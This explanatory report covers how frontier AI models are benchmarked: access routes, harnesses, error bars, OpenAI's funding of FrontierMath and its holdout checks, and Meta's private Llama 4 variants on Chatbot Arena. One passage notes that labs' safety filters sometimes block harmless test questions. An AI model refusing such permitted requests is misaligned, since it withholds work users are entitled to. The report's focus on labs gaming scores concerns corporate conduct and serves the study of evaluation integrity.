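# Fair Testing of Frontier AI Models: Access, Interfaces and Comparing Scores Across Labs

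## How independent testers reach a model and what a score measures

Frontier AI models are the most capable general AI systems. The companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are called labs. Independent testers are organisations that measure models they did not build. They run the labs' models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and publish the results, usually as percentages in a public ranking. Journalists, investors, officials and businesses choosing a model read the rankings, and labs quote them when they announce a new model.

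Testers of frontier models usually cannot obtain a copy of the model. It runs on computers operated by the lab or a hosting company, and testers send it questions and receive answers. The lab can therefore decide who tests a model before release, on what terms and with which settings. Several testers also take money or free computing from the labs they rank. These arrangements, as well as the models themselves, affect how far a score supports a comparison between labs.

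### The testers and their money

Three of the best-known testers are nonprofits. Epoch AI runs benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. The largest entry on its *Our funding* page is a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, and the page also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. The ARC Prize Foundation makes the ARC-AGI series of abstract puzzles and games. It accepts donations and computing credits from labs, discloses its donors, and promises that no sponsor can influence what it tests or delay a result. METR studies AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. It has taken no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs, but it uses "significant free tokens" from labs (tokens are the fragments of text that labs count to measure and bill model use).

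The other three are businesses. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one index. Its founders said in Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that nobody pays to appear on the public site and that their income comes from subscriptions and private benchmarking, some of it for companies that build AI. Vals AI tests models on legal, financial, medical and engineering work. It raised $40 million in August 2026 in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised it. Arena, earlier called LMArena and Chatbot Arena, has no fixed tasks. Visitors see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena sells evaluations to labs and other firms, and this business had reached annualised revenue of $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

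A tester can take a lab's money and still report honestly, and testers take it partly because testing is expensive. The founders of Artificial Analysis recalled spending hundreds of dollars in total on their early benchmarking. ARC Prize now caps the cost of a single run of one model at $10,000.

### One question, from prompt to percentage

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. To put a question to a model, the tester first wraps it in a prompt, the text that instructs the model how to reply, and picks a temperature, a setting that governs how random the model's wording is. The tester has complete control over both choices. Epoch AI compared four public code libraries that run this benchmark and found differing instructions and three different default temperatures. When it tried several such settings on OpenAI's gpt-oss, average scores ranged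 from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with identical settings showed the same spread.

The prompt then passes into the harness, which some testers call a scaffold. This is the software around the model during a test, and it supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. For a multiple-choice question the harness does very little. For a programming task it gives the model a command line and tools for editing files, and it determines what happens when the run exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. One remedy is compaction, in which the harness summarises the earlier parts of the run so that the model can continue. The tester chooses the harness, though a lab may have written it. Epoch AI found that on one coding benchmark the choice of harness alone could change a score by more than ten points.

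The harness sends the request through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model on someone else's computers. The lab designs the API and decides which settings testers can choose. An important one is reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Higher effort costs more and uses more inference compute, the computing a model uses to answer rather than to train. Labs may also offer two interfaces to the same model that give different results. OpenAI reported a gain of up to 3% on a coding benchmark from its newer Responses interface, while Epoch AI, according to its published settings, uses the older Chat Completions interface for OpenAI's models.

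The request now reaches the company that runs the model. This is the lab or a cloud partner if the model is closed, but may be any of a dozen hosting firms if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Some of these firms cut answers short or ignore a setting. The lab's safeguards also apply at this stage. These filters block requests on subjects such as hacking or biological weapons, and sometimes block a harmless test question. The tester may then receive a refusal, an error message, or a fallback answer from a second, weaker model, and has to decide how to handle each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* prescribes up to 30 attempts at a failed request and a manual review of whatever still fails. If every available API for a closed model blocks a question, this may lower the model's score, but Artificial Analysis considers the effect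 immaterial.

If the model returns an answer to a multiple-choice question, the tester's software finds the chosen letter and compares it with the key. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format. Under that rule, Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing yields 25%. Coding benchmarks run the model's program against a set of tests. Another AI model often grades open-ended work. For one of its benchmarks, Artificial Analysis spreads the grading across models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce a grader's bias toward related models. The published percentage is the average over all questions.

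The tester therefore controls both ends of this chain, but the lab or the host controls the middle, and the tester sees only the output of that part.

### Four routes to a model

The simplest route is the public API. The tester opens an account, pays the listed price and gets the same product as every other customer. However, this sends the test questions to the lab. If the lab kept them, they could end up in the training data of later models, a problem known as contamination. (It is also contamination if an agent finds the answers on the web during the test.) ARC Prize therefore requires every provider it tests to agree to zero data retention, which means that the company serving the model stores none of the prompts or outputs. It still calls the tasks it sends this way its Semi-Private set, because it accepts that some may leak over time. Testers can also use a holdout set, a group of problems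 or solutions that they keep from a lab that has seen the rest.

Early access under an agreement lets a tester work on a model before its release, normally through a private address on the lab's servers. This access can go deeper than the public product allows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) mentions that the outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research have worked with its models' reasoning traces, the records of intermediate reasoning, since GPT-5. But the lab chooses whom to invite, and the agreement may govern what the tester can publish and when. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers also need privacy from the lab, because without it they are hard to trust as independent.

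The model behind a private address may also differ from the one the public later receives. Micah Hill-Smith, a founder of Artificial Analysis, told Latent Space that the company guards against this by repeating its tests through "mystery shopper" accounts registered under other names. He said the labs know about the policy and none has objected, because each wants assurance that its competitors are not cheating. The company can run this check only once the model is on public sale.

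A tester who owns enough hardware can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the entire test without sending the questions to anyone else. Many testers instead rent the model from a hosting company and give up much of that control. Most of the strongest models are closed, so testers cannot download them.

A lab can also test its own model. It has no access problem and knows which settings suit the model best, but outsiders cannot easily check or match its conditions. Hill-Smith recalled that Google wanted to beat GPT-4's score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, so it gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra 32 worked examples for every topic. A better-documented case is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI ran the benchmark 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. It attributes the gap to differences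 in settings but could not trace them further, because published scores often omit the prompt and temperature. For newer models, Epoch AI found that the labs' own GPQA Diamond figures were in line with independent runs. A lab's figure is therefore not necessarily inflated, but two labs may have tested under different conditions, and a reader comparing their announcements cannot correct for this.

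### Three meanings of "fair"

In one sense, a test is fair when every model gets the same prompts, harness, budget and scoring. Artificial Analysis lists identical conditions among its principles, but it replaces its standard temperature when a lab recommends another, and it lets each reasoning model write answers as long as its maker allows. This is sensible, since a single temperature would handicap models tuned for a different one. "Identical conditions" can therefore mean that the same rule applies to every model, even if the resulting settings differ.

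Fairness can also mean comparing models at their best. The tester looks for the tools, settings and budget that produce the strongest performance from each model separately, a process called elicitation.

The remaining meaning, equal opportunity, is that every lab can take the test and has had the same chance to prepare. ARC Prize admits commercial APIs to its Verified Leaderboard only above $10 million in monthly revenue, because it reasons that a large customer base discourages a company from tuning its model to the benchmark. Vals AI keeps its test sets private but licenses a second private set, whose results correlate with the test, to companies for internal use. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, from Epoch AI (Epoch AI, *What is Epoch*). These arrangements affect which labs take the test and which have practised for it, but not the conditions during the test.

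Testing models under the same conditions and testing each at its best can produce opposite rankings. Suppose a tester gives two invented models, Alder and Birch, 500 programming tasks, 400 short and 100 long. Both models first use the same harness, which has no compaction. Birch's lab trained it to rely on compaction, so Birch runs out of room in its context window on nearly all the long tasks. The tester then repeats the test, running each model in the harness its lab recommends.

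| | Short tasks solved (of 400) | Long tasks solved (of 100) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, shared harness | 320 | 40 | 72% |
| Birch, shared harness | 336 | 4 | 68% |
| Alder, own harness | 320 | 50 | 74% |
| Birch, own harness | 336 | 59 | 79% |

Alder does better when both models are tested under the same conditions, but Birch does better when each model is at its best. Both results are correct. If Birch's lab had also practised on 200 similar tasks that Alder's lab never saw, both comparisons would fail the test of equal opportunity, and the table would not show this.

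In its May 2026 guide, OpenAI recommends choosing the harness to suit the claim being tested. For a controlled comparison, which claims that one system outperforms another under a shared setup, the tester holds tasks, scoring and budget fixed and uses either one shared harness or a small set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. For capability under strong elicitation, which claims that a system can do a certain kind of task when the setup draws out its strongest credible performance, the tester uses the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably employ. If the tester compares two systems, each in its own optimised setup, OpenAI wants the result labelled as a comparison of systems. A score that is still rising as the budget grows is a lower bound on what the model can do. In a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which the guide cites, raising the budget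 from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau.

The distinction is sound, though it comes from a company with a stake in the rankings. For controlled comparisons of coding agents, OpenAI suggests a shared harness, for example its own Codex CLI. Anyone can inspect the code, but a harness from one competitor may well suit that competitor's models better than the others. Epoch AI recommends a standardised harness such as mini-SWE-agent for comparing models, and leading products such as Claude Code for finding the limit of what is possible. It warns that customising the harness to each model invites tuning to the test. The worst case for a reader is a mixture of sources, such as Alder's 72% from an independent tester beside Birch's 79% from its lab's announcement. The seven-point gap is neither a controlled comparison of the two models nor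 a difference between the best results each can achieve.

### How precise a percentage is

Even with every setting fixed, a score is an estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. For tasks marked right or wrong it is

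SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of tasks. A model that scores 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond the same 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points and an interval from roughly 74% to 86%.

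The difference between two scores is noisier than either score, because both contribute error. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). Two models scoring near 80% must then differ by about 5 points on 500 tasks, or 8 points on 198, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap that decides first place in a ranking is often smaller.

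Comparing the models task by task, which statisticians call a paired comparison, gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them. Both models tend to fail the same tasks, so much of the luck in the choice of tasks affects both scores alike and cancels in the difference. Under the shared harness, Alder scored 72% and Birch 68%. If the scores are treated as unrelated, the difference of 4 points has a standard error of 2.9 points, which is compatible with no difference. But a tester who lines up the answers might find that both models solved 310 tasks, both failed 110, Alder alone solved 50 and Birch alone solved 30. Alder's lead then comes entirely from the 80 tasks where the models disagree. The standard error of the difference falls to √((80/500 − 0.04²)/500), about 1.8 points, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 7.5 points, so the lead is barely statistically significant.

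In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of real models in paired tests and found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired standard error of a difference is about as large as the standard error of one score on many benchmarks. Wang also separated the noise that comes from the choice of questions from the noise in a model's answers, which vary when the same question is repeated. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the noise in the answers, but that is often the larger part. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems, two typical models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart in an unpaired test and by 8 in a paired one. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

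A paired comparison needs both models' results on every task, but most rankings give only one number per model. Epoch AI publishes full logs for several of its benchmarks. For FrontierMath, it publishes them for only ten public questions because the rest must stay secret. When tasks are private, only the tester can make this more precise comparison.

The error bars that testers publish mean different things. Epoch AI draws one standard error to each side, which covers the true value about two times in three, whereas the founders of Artificial Analysis spoke of a 95% interval of plus or minus one point for their index. Vals AI computes the bar from the spread between runs for benchmarks that it runs several times. Wang objects to that method in general because every run uses the same questions, so the spread misses the variation that comes from which questions were chosen. Treating related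 questions as independent can also make error bars too narrow. Miller found that on a reading benchmark with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

All of these calculations treat the steps from prompt to score as fixed. Vals AI notes that the error bars on its single-run benchmarks leave out variation across prompts and deployment settings. A gap between two labs' scores can therefore be much larger than the reported error bars and still come from a token limit, a missing compaction feature or a blocked question.

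## FrontierMath, a mathematics test funded by OpenAI

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished, that Epoch AI built with more than 60 mathematicians. It has a base set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller set of research-level problems, Tier 4, which Epoch AI completed in 2025. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and the hardest take days. Each has one definite answer, often a whole number. The model can reason and run Python code before it submits its answer as a short program, and software compares the result with the answer key. This makes grading fast and consistent, but errors in the key make scores less accurate, and a score is meaningless if the lab has trained on the answers. OpenAI paid for the problems and holds most of the answer key.

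### The commission and the missing name

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible backers and chose OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems and provided money and technical expertise. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI. In January 2025 it explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that its contract had required OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI had asked for permission before the November announcement, but OpenAI granted it only ahead of the launch of its o3 model on December 20.

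On that day OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI added one sentence to its paper: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." The sentence did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had most of the solutions.

The contributors' complaints became more widely known through a post on the forum LessWrong and The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them. Many did not know about OpenAI's funding even after the o3 announcement. Contributors who would have refused to work for an AI company, or charged it more than a nonprofit, had no chance to do so.

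Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have pushed harder for the right to be open, particularly with the contributors. It had told some of them that a lab was paying, but not systematically, and it had never named the lab. In the January statement, Epoch AI admitted that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. OpenAI's terms explain why Epoch AI did not name it publicly, but Epoch AI was responsible for leaving some contributors to think no lab was involved.

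### What the contract covered and what it left to trust

OpenAI owns all 300 commissioned problems, including those whose solutions it has not seen. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but it cannot share the questions or answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It therefore could not have sold Anthropic or Google the same access, so from the start the test did not give labs equal opportunity.

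Besiroglu said OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Several critics urged Epoch AI to get it in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, since outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept the promise, and companies sometimes train on data without noticing.

A lab can also benefit from a benchmark without training on it, for example by testing many small experimental models on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. A commenter on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, another LessWrong post, asked whether OpenAI might have used the problems to validate a process reward model, which grades the steps of a solution and so helps train the main model. A promise about training data does not clearly rule this out. Nat McAleese of OpenAI went further, writing on Twitter that the company had not used FrontierMath data to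 guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The short time between the creation of the problems and the o3 announcement makes this plausible, but his statement does not cover later models.

Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on a holdout set, which it was still developing.

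### How the holdout works and what it can detect

Epoch AI planned to give OpenAI the statements of 50 problems but withhold their solutions. It would then run a model on all the problems and compare its score on those whose solutions OpenAI had with its score on the rest. A model that had benefited from the solutions should do worse on the rest. However, a lab with the statements could get around this check by paying mathematicians to solve the problems. For Tier 4, Epoch AI withheld the statements as well.

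Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact division for the first version of the benchmark, leaving aside the 12 problems that are public:

| | Private problems | Statements OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

The word "private" in the base set's file name has misled readers. The LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the base set is not the holdout. "Private" means only that the public cannot see the problems.

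Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors between the two scores. The two groups contain different problems, so the formula for the difference between two independent scores applies. If the groups are equally hard and a model solves 90% of Tiers 1–3, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/53 + 0.9 × 0.1/237), or 4.6 points, which makes the threshold about 9 points. For a model that solves half the problems, the threshold is 15 points. On Tier 4, which has only 48 problems, it is 17 points for a model that solves 90% and 28 points for one that solves 40%.

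The holdout can therefore reveal that a model has memorised the solutions, but it can easily miss a modest advantage. If access to the solutions added 8 points to a model's score on the 237 problems, its overall score would rise by 6.5 points, which is often more than the gap between the two best models. The holdout comparison would miss an advantage of this size more than half the time.

Epoch AI has published the comparison for several OpenAI models. It tested GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4* counts the problems solved in either run. The figures for GPT-5.2 Pro come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

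| Model | Set | Solved, solutions known to OpenAI | Solved, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. The difference is in the direction one would expect if access helped, but it is smaller than the 15 points needed. On Tier 4, all three models did better on problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was no evidence of over-fitting, which would mean that the model was specially tuned to the problems OpenAI had. It called neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

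The Tier 4 gaps are surprisingly large, though. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as big as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, and one as big as GPT-5.4 Pro's about 7% of the time, by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. Seeing a problem in advance is unlikely to make a model worse at it, so the 20 held-out problems were probably easier, or fewer of them had faulty answers.

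If the held-out problems are much easier, the comparison is weak evidence about OpenAI's advantage, because a model could gain a good deal from access and still score lower on the problems its lab had seen. A better check would use models from other labs as a control. If Claude and Gemini also scored 30 points higher on the held-out problems, OpenAI's gap would be unremarkable, but a 45-point gap for those models would suggest that OpenAI's had benefited from access. Epoch AI's three posts give the split only for OpenAI's models.

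### Errors in 42% of the problems

Errors in the problems turned out to be common. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a marketing and technology consultancy, reports that early human reviews had suggested about one problem in 20 needed correcting. In January 2026 Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 problems, one with a grading fault and one with a mistake in its statement, which raised the scores of several OpenAI models. In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems.

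Epoch AI released the corrected version 2 on June 12, 2026. In the base set, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and dropped 5. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 and dropped 7. The changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Of the 338 that remain, 295 are in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

Epoch AI's newsletter that day, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), reported that scores rose for all models while their ranking stayed similar. The size of the rise casts doubt on earlier interpretations of the benchmark. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, a researcher pooled every available run of every model, found that together they had solved 57% of the problems, and guessed that endless repetition would not get them past 70%. Much of this apparent limit on the models was probably due to the test's many faulty problems. On version 2, Anthropic's Claude Fable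 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3.

The errors had been harder to find because the answer key was secret. Outside mathematicians could not check it, and OpenAI was the only other company that could compare its models' answers with most of it.

The correction also provides evidence on the most serious suspicion against OpenAI, that it trained on the answer key. A model trained on the old key would have learned its wrong answers, so it would have scored well on version 1 and lost points on version 2. Digital Applied lists GPT-5.5 at about 35% on Tier 4 before the correction and 72.5% after it. The two figures come from different reports and may reflect different settings, and the correction alone cannot explain the whole rise. With 12 problems fixed, 7 removed and all other answers unchanged, a model could have gone from 17 of 48 to at most 29 of 41, or 71%. Some of the faulty problems may also have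 been among the 20 that OpenAI never had. Still, the rise is better evidence against memorisation than the holdout comparison, though it doesn't show whether OpenAI used the problems to choose between experimental models.

### Whether the access helped OpenAI

When version 2 appeared, OpenAI lost first place to a lab without access to the problems, despite any advantage OpenAI gained from owning them. Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4, against about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Epoch AI ran both models in its standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more expensive version, reached 78% on a secondary leaderboard that Digital Applied cites.

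OpenAI may still have gained something from its access, since nobody knows what GPT-5.5 would have scored without it. The scores on different tiers are slight evidence of a benefit. GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 both scored about 87% on Tiers 1–3, where OpenAI had every problem statement and four-fifths of the solutions. Fable 5 was ahead only on Tier 4, where OpenAI had seen less. But its ten-point lead there amounts to four problems out of 41 (two of the 43 are public and do not count), which could easily be luck.

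OpenAI retook the lead in September 2026. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists Astra at 97.6% on Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%, and both Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 at 87.8%. Astra's score matches 40 correct answers out of 41. OpenAI does not have the statements of some of those 41 problems, which suggests that Epoch AI ran or graded the test.

If so, the holdout is informative this time. Epoch AI removed seven problems from Tier 4, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems should still be in the set. Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least 12 of those 13, which prior access cannot explain. Astra has also helped to prove new results about prime numbers, for which no answer key existed. One is that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, which improves on the previous record of 240.

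Astra's lead over Anthropic is much less certain than its high score. Astra solved four more problems than Fable 5. If each model had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of those four, the same model would have solved all four one time in eight.

OpenAI changed the score it reported for Fable 5.1 several times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement. Fable 5.1's Tier 4 score was 87.8% in the first copy, 78% about three hours later, 83% the next day and 87.8% again in a later version. Astra's score stayed at 97.6% throughout. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers represented its best estimate. Fable 5.1's score varied by 9.8 points, as large as Astra's final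 lead over it. Readers who want to compare the two models should take both scores from Epoch AI.

On balance, the evidence is against the crudest form of cheating, and it shows that OpenAI's best model can solve problems the company had not seen. It does not rule out an advantage of several points on version 1, where most of the well-known records were set. The comparisons that might have settled this had no control group, and the Tier 4 test, with a score of 97.6%, is too easy to reveal an advantage for newer models.

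There is also no sign that Epoch AI gave favourable results to companies that paid it. It reported that Fable 5 placed first on a benchmark that OpenAI had funded. In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, and Epoch AI published a score of 2% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* discloses the payment and notes that technical errors affected 8 of the 48 problems in that run. The OpenAI commission did harm because OpenAI, which competes on the test, decided when the public could learn of its role, and because its ownership kept competitors from getting the same material.

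### Selling the answer-checker

Epoch AI developed its next mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, independently and owns it alone. The benchmark, which Epoch AI expanded in July 2026, consists of questions that mathematicians have seriously tried and failed to answer. There is no list of solutions for a sponsor to see, so each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution. This works for problems that ask for a specific object, such as whole numbers that satisfy an equation, because checking such an object can be easy even when finding it is hard. Epoch AI guesses that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could confirm.

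Any party can buy access to the verifiers, and the proceeds help pay the mathematicians who write the problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* lists OpenAI as the only buyer at the July 2026 launch and lists no later buyers. In its project description, *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI has committed to offering access on the same terms to every buyer and giving none of them exclusive access. Anthropic and Google could therefore buy the same access as OpenAI, which the contract for the original problems did not allow.

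A verifier can still help a lab do well on the benchmark. Epoch AI gives each model four attempts at a problem. A lab with the verifier can make thousands, learn immediately whether any has worked, and use the verdicts as a signal in training. A correct solution is a mathematical discovery however many attempts failed first, but this access can seriously distort comparisons between labs, because a paying lab's model may have practised on the exact problems with the exact checker. To limit this distortion, Epoch AI doesn't report percentage scores for individual models. It records which problems AI has solved, has a mathematician confirm each solution, and retires the problem from the benchmark.

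## Chatbot Arena and the private testing of Llama 4

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, write the questions and judge the answers, so there is no answer key for a sponsor to own. Researchers at UC Berkeley started the site in 2023, and it later became a company. In April 2025, Meta advertised its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, with the Arena rating of a different version. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper published the same month, argued that Arena let a few large labs test many versions in private and publish only the best result.

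### From votes to ratings

Arena calls each vote between two anonymous answers a battle, and visitors can also declare a tie. It first rated models with Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game. It later switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which takes all battles together and finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. The probability that a visitor prefers model A to model B is then

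P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of its battles with B. A lead of 20 points corresponds to 53%. Only differences matter, since adding 50 points to every rating would leave all the predictions unchanged.

The formula also ranks models that have never been paired in a battle. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100 points, A leads C by 200 points and should win 76% of their battles. This inference holds only if each model's battles are an unbiased sample, the mix of prompts is stable, and a chain of battles links every pair of models.

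Ratings have a margin of error, which shrinks as votes accumulate. For a model that wins about half its battles, each percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points. If its opponents' ratings are well established, the standard error after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000.

### The version of Llama 4 that ranked second

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick as an open-weight model in early April 2025. In its announcement, Meta reported a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put that version second on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. The downloadable version was different, and several testers found that it performed noticeably worse outside the Arena than the experimental version's rank suggested.

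According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version fell to fifth place under style control, Arena's statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. Arena then published more than 2,000 of its battles, with the prompts, answers and votes. The model wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this version to please human voters. Arena promised to change its policies and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd on April 12. The Decoder cautioned that many models differed only marginally, so a drop of 30 places does not by itself mean a large drop in quality.

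Ashley Gabriel, a Meta spokesperson, replied that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants", according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, a copy of a report by The Verge. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed uneven quality on hosting services that were still adjusting their software. Hosting problems may explain some complaints about the public model, but they don't explain why Meta had a separate version on Arena. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

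The rating of 1417 may well have been accurate for the model that received it. Visitors preferred its answers, and more votes would probably have confirmed this. But Meta misled readers by using the rating to promote a release that did not include that model.

### Private variants and the luck of the best

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper later presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, covers about two million battles, 243 models and 42 providers. Some of its researchers worked with Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. The team collected a sample of battles from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model consistently named one company, they attributed it to that company. The researchers acknowledge that this method can misidentify a model's maker, because models sometimes answer inconsistently.

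The researchers attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the vision leaderboard, which ranks models that handle images, for a total of 43. The startup Reka had one, and the academic labs had none. Meta was about to launch Llama 4 during those months, so the count probably exaggerates the usual difference between Meta and labs that launched models at other times.

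Arena let companies withdraw private variants and published scores only for models that became public. A company could therefore test many variants and release the one with the highest rating. Selecting the highest rating makes the published score too high even if the variants are equally good. Suppose all 27 have a true rating of 1,300 and each measurement has a standard error of 10 points. A single variant has a 16% chance of scoring above 1,310 by luck, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does so is 99%. On average, the highest of 27 results is 2.0 standard errors above the true value, so the company should expect to publish a rating of about 1,320.

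| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess, 1,200 votes each | Expected excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

Most of the excess comes from the first ten variants. Twenty points would change only about three votes in a hundred, but they can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard.

A retest removes the excess if Arena rates the chosen model only on votes cast after the choice. The new rating is as likely to be too low as too high, so the expected excess is zero. If Arena adds the new votes to the old ones, the excess shrinks gradually. With 1,200 old votes, the 20-point excess falls to 10 points after 1,200 new votes and to 2 after 10,800. To prevent the selection from starting again, the retest must also use the same model, and the company must not be able to withdraw a disappointing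 result.

If the variants really differ, some of the gain will remain however many new votes are cast, because the company has found the version that Arena's visitors like best. A lab that tested only one version had no chance to get this advantage in the ranking.

The researchers tried this on the site itself. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a 95% interval of about ±20 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

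The paper's simulation produced bigger effects, but its figures conflict. A summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Even the smaller gain implies that the simulated ratings varied by about 27 points, nearly three times the measurement error in the example above. Neither figure measures what Meta gained.

### Who received the prompts

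Private testing also gives labs data. Each battle sends a real user's prompt to a lab's model, and a lab that serves the model through its own API can see every one of these prompts. A lab whose model runs on another company's servers could ask Arena for only 20% of the data from that model's battles. When the researchers increased the number of their own private variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

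*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, 68 times the share of leading academic and nonprofit labs. These shares can overlap, since both models in a battle get the same prompt.

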